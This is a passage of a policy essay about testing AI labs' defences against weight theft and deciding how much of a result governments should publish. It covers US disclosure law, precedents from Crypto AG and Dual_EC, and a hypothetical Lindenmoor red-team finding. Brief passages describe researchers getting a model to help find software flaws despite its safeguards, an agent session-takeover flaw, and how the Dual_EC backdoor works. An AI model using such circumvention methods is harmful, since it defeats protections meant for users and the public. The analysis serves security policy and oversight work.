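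The act expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. The next extension became law on 3 February, ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the first expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes. A stopgap funding bill then extended the act to 11 December 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

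The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Two obstacles in the Senate have little to do with whether the protections work. The Senate's defence bill stalled in July, when Democrats voted against starting debate, citing military action involving Iran and the level of spending. Separately, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

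If the act expires, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected. But a lab planning a year of cooperation with government testers can't be sure that a flaw it reports in the spring will have the same protection as one it reports today.

### Critical infrastructure information

A 2002 law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and phone networks, when a company voluntarily submits it to the Department of Homeland Security. CISA runs the protection programme. The company must ask for protection when it submits the material, and the material must not normally be public.

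This law is stricter than the 2015 act. Without the company's consent, nobody may use a good-faith submission directly in a civil lawsuit. Officials and contractors need training and a homeland security reason to read a submission, and a federal employee who knowingly leaks one can go to prison for up to a year. Congress and GAO can see submissions, and prosecutors can use them in criminal cases.

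The government may still warn the public about a threat it learned of this way, but it must protect the identity of the company that supplied the information. That would be hard because there are so few frontier developers.

The 2002 law protects a list of weaknesses that a lab submits to the government, but it doesn't restrict information that the government obtains independently. If a red team finds the same weaknesses by itself, the law doesn't stop officials from publishing the team's conclusions, although classification or the terms of the test might.

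It is also unclear whether an AI lab qualifies as critical infrastructure. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, but the legal definition depends on how much the country would suffer if a system were disabled or destroyed. That definition may not capture the harm from stolen model weights, because copying them leaves the lab running as before.

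### Trade secrets after Argus Leader

FOIA's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone outside the government. For decades, if a company had been compelled to provide information, lower courts generally required proof that releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The justices ruled six to three that the government could withhold the figures. They held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

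Justice Stephen Breyer, in partial dissent, would have required that disclosure cause some genuine harm to the business. He argued that the public shouldn't lose a way to examine the relationship between government and business whenever both prefer privacy. His objection applies closely to AI labs, because a lab that wants its security records kept private and an agency that wants the lab's cooperation would both be happy to agree on a promise of secrecy.

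Congress had already amended FOIA in 2016 to require agencies to foresee harm from releasing a record before withholding it, and judges have disagreed about what this requirement adds in trade-secret cases. The trade-secret exemption doesn't prevent Congress from seeing the material. Agencies normally notify a company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop them.

The exemption is weaker for conclusions that officials reach themselves. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release records of its emergency lending, because the Fed's own decisions to lend were not information obtained from the banks. By the same reasoning, a lab's network diagrams would be exempt, but a government team's judgement about the lab might not be, unless it revealed what was in the diagrams. If the judgement were classified, though, a FOIA request for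 it would fail for that reason.

### What the June order promises developers

Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of new models, offers developers some protection by agreement. Its text in the Federal Register lists confidentiality, nondisclosure and "insider-risk" requirements for government access. The insider-risk requirements matter because a model held in a government laboratory is an additional copy that could be stolen, including by a disloyal official.

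The access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to selected "trusted partners", who get it before the public does. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted in June that officials still had to write the specific confidentiality and intellectual property terms.

Only Congress can add an exemption to FOIA, so the order can't create one. But a written promise of secrecy would help a developer argue under *Argus Leader* that its information is already exempt. If the promise covers only the company's own material, officials can still publish their conclusions about it, but a promise covering "all information arising from testing" could let the developer block publication of those conclusions.

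Officials would need separate terms to test a lab's defences, but they would probably start from the same template.

### California's incident reports

California's SB 53 generally requires companies to explain their redactions, but the federal protections do not. SB 53 also requires companies to keep the unredacted version, which would be useful evidence in an enforcement case. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's ban on false statements excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could probably have used that defence if it had claimed during 2025 that its biological weapons filters were running on all its traffic.

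SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office can share them with the governor, legislators and federal officials, and from 1 January 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary that combines the incidents.

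The definition of an incident greatly limits what this can reveal about theft. Stealing a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights and use them quietly for years, and the developer would not have to report it as an incident. Even a theft that did count would appear only in an anonymized summary.

### What public companies must tell investors

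Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules adopted in 2023 require a public company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident, but can leave out technical details whose disclosure would interfere with its response.

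The Attorney General can delay the announcement if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. A second can add another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases a third can add 60, for a total of 120 days. AT&T received two delays in 2024 after hackers copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and told the public in July.

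A public company that discovered the theft of its model weights would probably have to announce it, though perhaps up to four months late. It wouldn't have to announce that a government red team had reached the weights, because the disclosure rule covers unauthorised access and the testers had permission. The rule therefore helps the public learn about thefts, but not about security weaknesses that could allow one.

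A company can also mislead investors by describing a known problem as a future possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept reporting that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over those reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

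### The SolarWinds security statement

The SEC went further after the SolarWinds breach. In October 2023 it sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, partly over a website statement claiming that SolarWinds controlled access carefully and enforced strong passwords. The SEC quoted internal messages that described much weaker practices, including the product password "solarwinds123".

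In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found the company's general warnings to investors about hacking adequate, and its press releases and blog posts about its commitment to security promotional and too vague to sue over. But he let the fraud claim over the website statement continue, because what the statement said about passwords and access was specific enough to be false. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

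The ruling gives investors some protection against specific falsehoods, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid specific claims. A company can safely say "We take security very seriously", but saying "We meet SL3" exposes it to a lawsuit if someone later finds that it didn't. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise it to be precise with officials, who must keep its information secret, and vague with everyone else.

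### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic has faced these pressures since November 2026, when it went public on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, went public in June, and Google's parent has been public for years.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* summarises a warning in the 335-page filing that hackers, including those working for states, could gain access to proprietary information about the company's models. The warning is less specific than what Anthropic admitted in its August risk report. The article doesn't mention any security rating or test result.

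If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. But the SEC doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

The law on critical infrastructure information doesn't rule out these lawsuits either. In a securities case, a company can't use that law to protect statements it made in its SEC filings.

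### Do the protections hide negligence?

The best argument for strong protections is that companies can refuse to share most of this information. No law requires an American lab to let government hackers attack its network. If a bad result could lead to a lawsuit, a sensible lab would decline, and officials would know as little as the public does. Early publicity can also help criminals. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not disclosed the attack, apparently to put more pressure on the victim to pay. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw its incident disclosure rule.

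But legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share much. The homeland security inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, when the 2015 act was in force. The act's six-week lapse in 2025 would be a better test of the protections if CISA published how much companies shared before, during and after it.

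Companies sometimes cooperate with government reviews even when they expect bad publicity. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud. The board couldn't compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated, and the report blamed the company's avoidable errors and poor security culture. Microsoft had strong reasons to help, since the breach was already public and the government was a major customer. A lab with an undisclosed weakness would have less to gain. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

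The criticism that secrecy hides negligence is strongest when officials know about a weakness and the company doesn't fix it. Customers and investors don't know about the weakness, so they can't respond to it by leaving or objecting. Power grid regulators, for example, kept utilities' names out of penalty notices even after repairs.

Aviation offers a useful compromise. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes many of the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty for breaking a rule, but only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has not broken the rules in the previous five years. An AI lab could have similar protection, but only for weaknesses it reports promptly and repairs on schedule.

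## Whether other countries accept one government's word

American rules on lawsuits and trade secrets matter little to a German bank or a Brazilian ministry that uses an American AI model. If the American or British government announced that its country's AI labs were secure, foreign users couldn't vote out the officials responsible, and no committee would read the classified findings on their behalf. They would have to judge the statement partly by that government's record, and the American record includes some long-running deceptions.

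### The Swiss company the CIA owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. They rigged many of the machines so that their codebreakers could read the messages. More than 120 countries were customers, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The BND pulled out in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

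Suspicions had surfaced long before then. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and the Baltimore Sun described the rigging in 1995. The company denied it, and many customers kept buying. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story, based partly on the CIA's internal history. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

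Customers had trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral. The operation also depended on two allied governments keeping it secret, so a country outside an alliance has reason to doubt a statement even if several allies sign it.

The United States gained from reading the messages of Crypto AG's customers, but it would gain nothing from letting China steal an American lab's weights, so it has less reason to lie about the lab's security. It could still exaggerate how secure American labs are to help them sell abroad. A foreign customer may also worry that American agencies can read what it types into a model, and a true statement that the weights are safe from hackers wouldn't address that concern.

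### A standard with a hidden weakness

The case of Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers, bears more directly on AI. NIST vouched for it, and NIST now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an obvious candidate to vouch for AI labs.

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. NIST approved Dual_EC in 2006, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members come from many countries, adopted it too. The NSA had written the method and supplied two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It releases most of *sQ* as its random output and uses *sP* to make its next secret. Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply the output by *d*:

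*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the next secret, and therefore all later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can recover them by trying about 65,000 possibilities. Calculating *d* from the two points is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, using Snowden's documents, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Outsiders have never proved that the NSA kept a copy of *d*. NIST said it would not deliberately weaken a standard. That may well be true, because it had relied on the NSA's expertise, and an honest agency can unknowingly pass on another agency's false assurance.

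The June 2026 executive order authorises the NSA to decide which AI models are advanced enough for the government's voluntary reviews, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

### How foreign buyers reacted in 2013

Some foreign customers reacted quickly to the Snowden disclosures. Cisco, the network equipment maker, reported in November 2013 that its orders had fallen sharply in China, Brazil and Russia, and its executives partly blamed the disclosures. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's that December, and the German government decided in 2014 to end a contract with the phone company Verizon.

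Most buyers stayed with American companies, which still held about 70% of Europe's cloud computing market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Customers may have trusted these companies or seen no good alternative, and we can't tell which from market share alone.

Courts and technical committees were freer to act on their distrust. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States based on American privacy promises. It struck down the replacement in 2020, largely because of surveillance under laws such as Section 702. When the European Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, it relied partly on the PCLOB, the privacy board that lost its quorum in January 2025. A lower EU court upheld the third arrangement in September 2025.

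At ISO, delegates from several countries, including American allies, opposed two new encryption methods that the NSA had designed. Some openly cited Dual_EC. ISO abandoned the proposal in 2018, although nobody had published a hidden weakness in either method.

### Certificates that cross borders

Governments do accept one another's security findings in some fields. The Common Criteria are a shared set of rules for testing security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept certificates issued by other members. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national authority certifies the result and normally publishes a report that specifies the version and configuration tested. Members also examine one another's certification authorities.

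Members used to recognise each other's certificates up to level 4 on a seven-level scale of test depth. Since a revision in 2014, they have had to recognise only those up to level 2, unless the laboratory tested the product against requirements the members wrote together. A government can also refuse to rely on a foreign certificate for a product that will protect classified information. China and Russia don't belong to the arrangement.

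Certificates above the recognised level can also be wrong. In 2017 Czech researchers and colleagues found that some Infineon chips, certified well above level 2, generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

A certificate for an AI lab would be harder to write than one for a smart card, because a smart card stays the same after testing while a lab keeps changing its staff, software and data centres. The national security exception would also matter more, because the governments most interested in a lab's security would be the ones using its models for secret work, and they could use it to refuse the certificate.

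### Attesting that a bank was tested

The European Union's rules for banks involve sharing less information. Since January 2025 its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required large or otherwise important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks, normally at least every three years. Afterwards the firm gives the authority in charge of the test a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, so that authorities in other member states can accept the test without ordering another.

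The attestation confirms that the test took place and describes its scope, but doesn't disclose what the testers found. The bank's supervisor, which has power over it, receives the summary of the findings and the repair plan. Authorities in other countries rely on that supervisor to act on the findings.

The system works because every authority follows the same law and may later need the others' cooperation. If Britain and France agreed on a method for testing AI labs, a British attestation that a lab had been tested could spare it a second test in France. A French citizen would learn from the attestation only that the test had taken place. No agreed method for testing AI labs exists yet.

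### Joint tests of AI models

Cooperation between national AI institutes has focused on testing models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results. That November ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, launched an international network of institutes, which has since run joint exercises to compare testing methods. These exercises showed that small differences in set-up could change a model's score, so countries have good reason to agree on methods before relying on each other's results.

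In 2025 CAISI came closer to testing a developer's own systems when its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let someone take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a day. This was still a test of a product, and it gave little evidence about whether a thief could reach the model's weights.

Foreign institutes also depend on the companies for access, as Britain's institute found in September when Anthropic didn't submit its latest model. Earlier in the year, the American government showed that it could cut off access too.

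### When the voucher controls access

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued the order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality.

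| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The order arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic shut off access |
| 26 June | The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls; Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 with the government |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

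Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back in the June approval. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's account, describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

By Anthropic's account, the government's evidence was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the problem only verbally. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. The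 government may have had other reasons that it didn't share.

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for allies. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that even a close ally could lose access without notice. The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

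The episode makes American assurance harder to interpret abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards, old and new, "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had just restricted the model, so one part of the department praised safeguards that had worried another. Bove reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign government could reasonably ask whether an American assessment was based on security or on American policy at the time.

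Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a fixed procedure for reviewing new models instead of case-by-case decisions. If the criteria were published, foreign governments would benefit too, because they could compare each decision with them.

### Brussels asks for itself

The European Commission has started requesting information from AI companies directly. Its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many concerned copyright and training data, but others went to developers of the most advanced models.

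*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), an article from the certification business Nemko Digital, reports that the European Commission asked developers for evidence of cyber and physical protection, including measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get and how developers respond to their recommendations. In October the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

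These requests are binding, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission obtains access, appoints independent experts and protects confidential information, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on developers' word.

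A lab therefore has to answer to an authority that doesn't depend on the American government's opinion. That is an advantage over a statement from that government, but a written answer is still the company's own description. The power to evaluate a model may not extend to testing a company's network in San Francisco by attacking it. Only about 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission hasn't published the answers, so Europeans would have to trust the Commission instead of the American government.

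It also needs access that the American government could block. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, note that the Commission acknowledged in its July action plan that non-transparent processes often determine whether frontier capabilities are available. If an order like June's coincided with a European evaluation, a company could face a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it.

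### A joint assessment by allies

Allied governments could test labs together. Britain's NCSC and the NSA already work closely, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain would contribute a lab to test as well as expertise. A combined team would agree on which attacker to imitate and test each lab by the same method. The governments would share a classified annex containing the attack paths and intelligence, and each would sign a public summary.

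Each signature on a joint assessment would mean more if every government were free to publish a dissent or refuse to sign. American allies didn't automatically endorse US claims about Russia's 9M729 missile, even though they depended on American intelligence. In a joint assessment, governments would watch the test themselves, so their agreement would be better evidence.

American companies would have good reason to object to foreign officials holding a description of how to steal their weights, since each extra copy of the annex could itself be stolen. The annex could record how far the testers got but leave out the exact steps until the lab had repaired the flaws. The governments would also need a written exemption for foreign testers, because an order like June's would otherwise stop the testing once it involved a restricted model.

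Britons, Australians and Canadians would have more reason to believe a joint summary than a purely American one. Sceptical readers in Brazil or India would have less reason to believe it, because the CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments. Britain's Huawei reports offer a partial remedy, because engineers anywhere could read the technical findings and judge them without trusting GCHQ.

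### Inspectors, and what China might accept

An international inspectorate would be more credible to countries outside the alliance, but also harder to build. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and seal containers to detect whether any has gone missing. A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so counting them would not reveal the theft. Inspectors of AI labs would therefore have to examine the labs' defences, and would learn where they were weak. If the inspectors included Chinese officials, the United States would be revealing those weaknesses to one of the states it most wants to keep out.

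From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed equipment that could confirm a sealed container held plutonium with agreed properties without revealing a weapon's design. The governments never put it into use. A comparable device at an AI lab might confirm that the limit on outgoing data was working and show only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to trust the device, and it would check only one of many controls.

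Peer review by invitation is a more realistic model. When a government invites it, the IAEA sends an international team to advise on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The detailed report stays confidential, but the agency usually announces the visit and its general conclusions. The United States hosted a mission in 2013 and China hosted one in 2017, so both have let foreign experts review some of their security against theft. A similar visit to an AI lab could compare its practices with an agreed standard without attempting a break-in.

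Even that would require more agreement than the American and Chinese governments have shown on AI. In July 2026 American officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The Chinese side defended the technique as standard and made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

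China might accept a duty to warn more easily. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI version could require each government to tell the other if criminals or terrorists had stolen the weights of a dangerous model. Such a warning wouldn't reveal how any lab defends itself, and both governments have reason to fear such theft. They would have to limit the duty to copied weights, because a wider definition of theft would bring back the argument over distillation.

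## Applying the precedents to a finding about one AI lab

Allied testers, inspectors and peer reviewers would all have to decide what to tell the public when a lab does badly. Officials have made that decision many times about other secrets, and the table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who tested | What they released | What they withheld, and did they admit it? | Who outside could check | What happened later |
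|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei reports | Huawei's own centre, under GCHQ | Company's name, level of assurance, technical findings | Where the flaws were; yes | Network operators, auditors | Later reports repeated the main findings |
| Pentagon weapons | Military test teams | Examples of break-ins | Weapons' names; yes | GAO | Pentagon's own testing office agreed |
| Federal security ratings | Inspectors general, accountants | Named scores | Scores of the most secret agencies; partly | GAO, Congress | Personnel office ignored an accurate warning |
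| Airport screening | Inspector general | General weaknesses | Failure rate; yes | Congress | Leak: screeners failed 67 of 70 tests |
| CISA advisories | CISA | Route of the attack | Organisation's name; yes | Only the organisation itself | Nothing public |
| Nuclear plant raids | NRC, with industry's mock attackers | National count of failures | Plants' names; yes | Two congressional committees | NRC is dropping pass and fail |
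| Arms control reports | State Department, intelligence agencies | Graded findings on named countries | Evidence, some findings; yes | Congress, allies | Right about a Soviet radar, doubtful on "yellow rain" |
| Pakistan certifications | Intelligence agencies | One signed sentence | Evidence of a weapons programme; no | Nobody free to object publicly | Declassified records showed the programme |
| Phone records | Agencies running the programme | A claim of 54 successes | Details of most cases; yes | Privacy board | Board found no decisive case |
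| Iraq white paper | Intelligence agencies | Confident summary | Caveats, dissenters' names; no | Senators bound to secrecy | Inspectors found no stockpiles |
| Grid penalties | Grid regulators | The failure, rule and fine | Utility's name; yes | FERC | Journalists named Duke; regulators ended the notices |
| Foreign investment agreements | Monitors, government agencies | Notes on some fines | Most names, monitors' reports; yes | Congress, in part | Senate inquiry into similar telecoms agreements found few visits |

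The statements about Pakistan's bomb and Iraq's weapons misled the public most. Officials with a policy to defend made them without disclosing what they had left out, and people who knew better could not contradict them publicly at the time. GAO and the Huawei board gave readers concrete findings to weigh and explained what they had withheld, and their conclusions have held up.

Not every case fits. GCHQ was largely reviewing its own strategy when it led the Huawei board, but it still published damning results. The "yellow rain" accusation was specific but doubtful, and the personnel office's auditors gave an accurate warning that made little difference. Admitting an omission helps only if something useful remains, and very little remained after officials classified the airport results.

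Organisations have usually published either a name, as the Huawei board did, or a method, as CISA did. None in the table set out to publish both, although both became public in the Duke Energy case.

The last column makes secretive organisations look better than they should. We can compare the Iraq and airport statements with the secret findings because someone declassified or leaked those findings. Nobody has done so for the foreign investment monitors, so their lack of known failures is not evidence that the system works.

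### One invented finding, published five ways

In this invented example, government testers imitate a leading state hacking organisation and make five separate attempts to copy the model weights of an AI lab called Lindenmoor. Two succeed, one starting with a contractor's stolen account and the other using a flaw in another company's software. Lindenmoor closes the first route in three weeks, but the software's maker needs five months to fix the flaw. The full assessment is classified.

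| Format | What officials would publish | What an attacker learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level rating | "Lindenmoor meets SL3 but not SL4." | A capable state could probably get in | Which attackers to worry about, but not how hard anyone tested |
| Yes-or-no certification | "No foreign government is known to hold Lindenmoor's weights." | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Anonymous advisory | "At one AI developer, testers took over a contractor's account and copied the model weights." | A method to try at every lab | How a theft could happen, but not where |
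| Banded count | "Attempts: 0–9. Successes: 0–4." | Nothing | Nothing, since a lab that stopped every attempt would publish the same |
| Named report | "Testers imitating a leading state service tried five times and reached Lindenmoor's weights twice. One weakness remains. We have left out the routes, our tools and our intelligence on foreign services." | Theft is possible and one way in is still open | The result, the attacker imitated and what is missing |

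The level rating is convenient but requires more evidence than this test produced. Five attempts by testers imitating spies don't show whether Lindenmoor can stop criminals, and a strict assessor might not give it even SL3, since criminals steal contractors' accounts too. The reported SL3 rating of OpenAI and Anthropic also leaves readers unsure what the assessors tried.

The certification has the same weakness as the Pakistan certifications, because officials could truthfully sign it until the day the weights were stolen. If Congress had instead demanded a certification that testers did not reach the weights, nobody could have signed it, and the public might have wrongly concluded that spies already had the weights.

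The advisory would help security staff at other labs most. But it has to omit the software flaw until the maker fixes it, and the field is so small that readers would probably soon work out which lab it described.

Bands work better for large numbers than for small ones. If officials published "Successes: 1–4", they would reveal the important fact, that there had been at least one success, and hide only the exact number.

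Only the named report would let a customer, investor or legislator pressure Lindenmoor, but it would also help a thief most. I think the extra help is small, because a foreign service that wants the weights is probably already trying to steal them. The exception is the sentence about the remaining weakness, which could encourage the service to hurry.

Readers could also misread "two of five" as a 40% chance of theft. Five attempts are too few to pin down a rate. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 40% chance, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time.

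### Why a clean result needs a description of the test

Suppose the testers had failed every time and officials had published only that fact. A reader who thinks it 70% likely that a lab can be breached would want to know how good the testers were.

If 70 of 100 labs can be breached and the test catches a breachable lab 60% of the time, it catches 42 of them and misses 28. The 30 secure labs also get clean results, so 28 of the 58 labs with clean results can be breached. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a lab can be breached only from 70% to about 48%.

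Lindenmoor shows how much the answer depends on effort. Assume each attempt on a breachable lab independently has a 40% chance of success.

| Attempts | Chance of catching a breachable lab | Reader's estimate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 2 | 64% | 46% |
| 5 | 92% | 15% |

"Testers did not reach the weights" would be equally true after one failed attempt or five, but the reader should put the chance that the weights are reachable at 58% after one and 15% after five. In practice, 15% is too optimistic because one team's attempts tend to share the same blind spots.

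Testers can't know their catch rate exactly, but they can publish what it depends on: which attackers they imitated, how many attempts they made and for how long, what access they started with, and which systems were off limits. They could also estimate it by planting ten known weaknesses in a replica of a lab's network and counting how many they find. Publishing this information would not show an attacker where a real lab is weak.

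### Proposals for publishing results

No American rule requires officials to publish any version of such a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that NSPM-11 directs the NSA and other agencies to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. That work could easily produce a finding like Lindenmoor's. NIST's earlier agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency either.

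The White House kept even its method for testing models secret. It finished the framework by August but still had not published it in September, and companies did not have to disclose their results or whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, five Democratic senators had asked for a public framework and an unclassified answer to their questions, with a classified annex if needed. They argued that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported.

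Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy on the grounds that the tests mainly give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. The argument is weaker for tests of a lab's defences, because testers who reach the weights have a clear result that officials can report without describing any hacking ability.

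The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with co-sponsors from both parties. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on its methods, its findings and any limits on its access. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and describe and justify each redaction. Developers would also have to report unauthorised access to weights to the government within 72 hours, even if no one was harmed, which is much stricter than California's rule on stolen weights.

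The verifier could still judge Lindenmoor favourably, even if a foreign service could steal its weights. The verifier's overall judgement is about catastrophic risk, and the bill considers a developer's precautions acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The public might not learn the details either, since developers may redact whatever is reasonably necessary to protect cybersecurity or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A Commerce official would settle disputes about redactions, and nobody could use FOIA to obtain the reports the department holds.

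Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill because verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work failed in practice. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill does give verifiers a good reason to report bad news, because a verifier that found a weakness and recommended an adequate fix could keep its licence even if the developer ignored the advice.

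Congress has not voted on the bill. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The main dispute is whether the bill should override stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor, published an outline on 19 November that would preserve those laws, but that the revised text had not appeared a week later.

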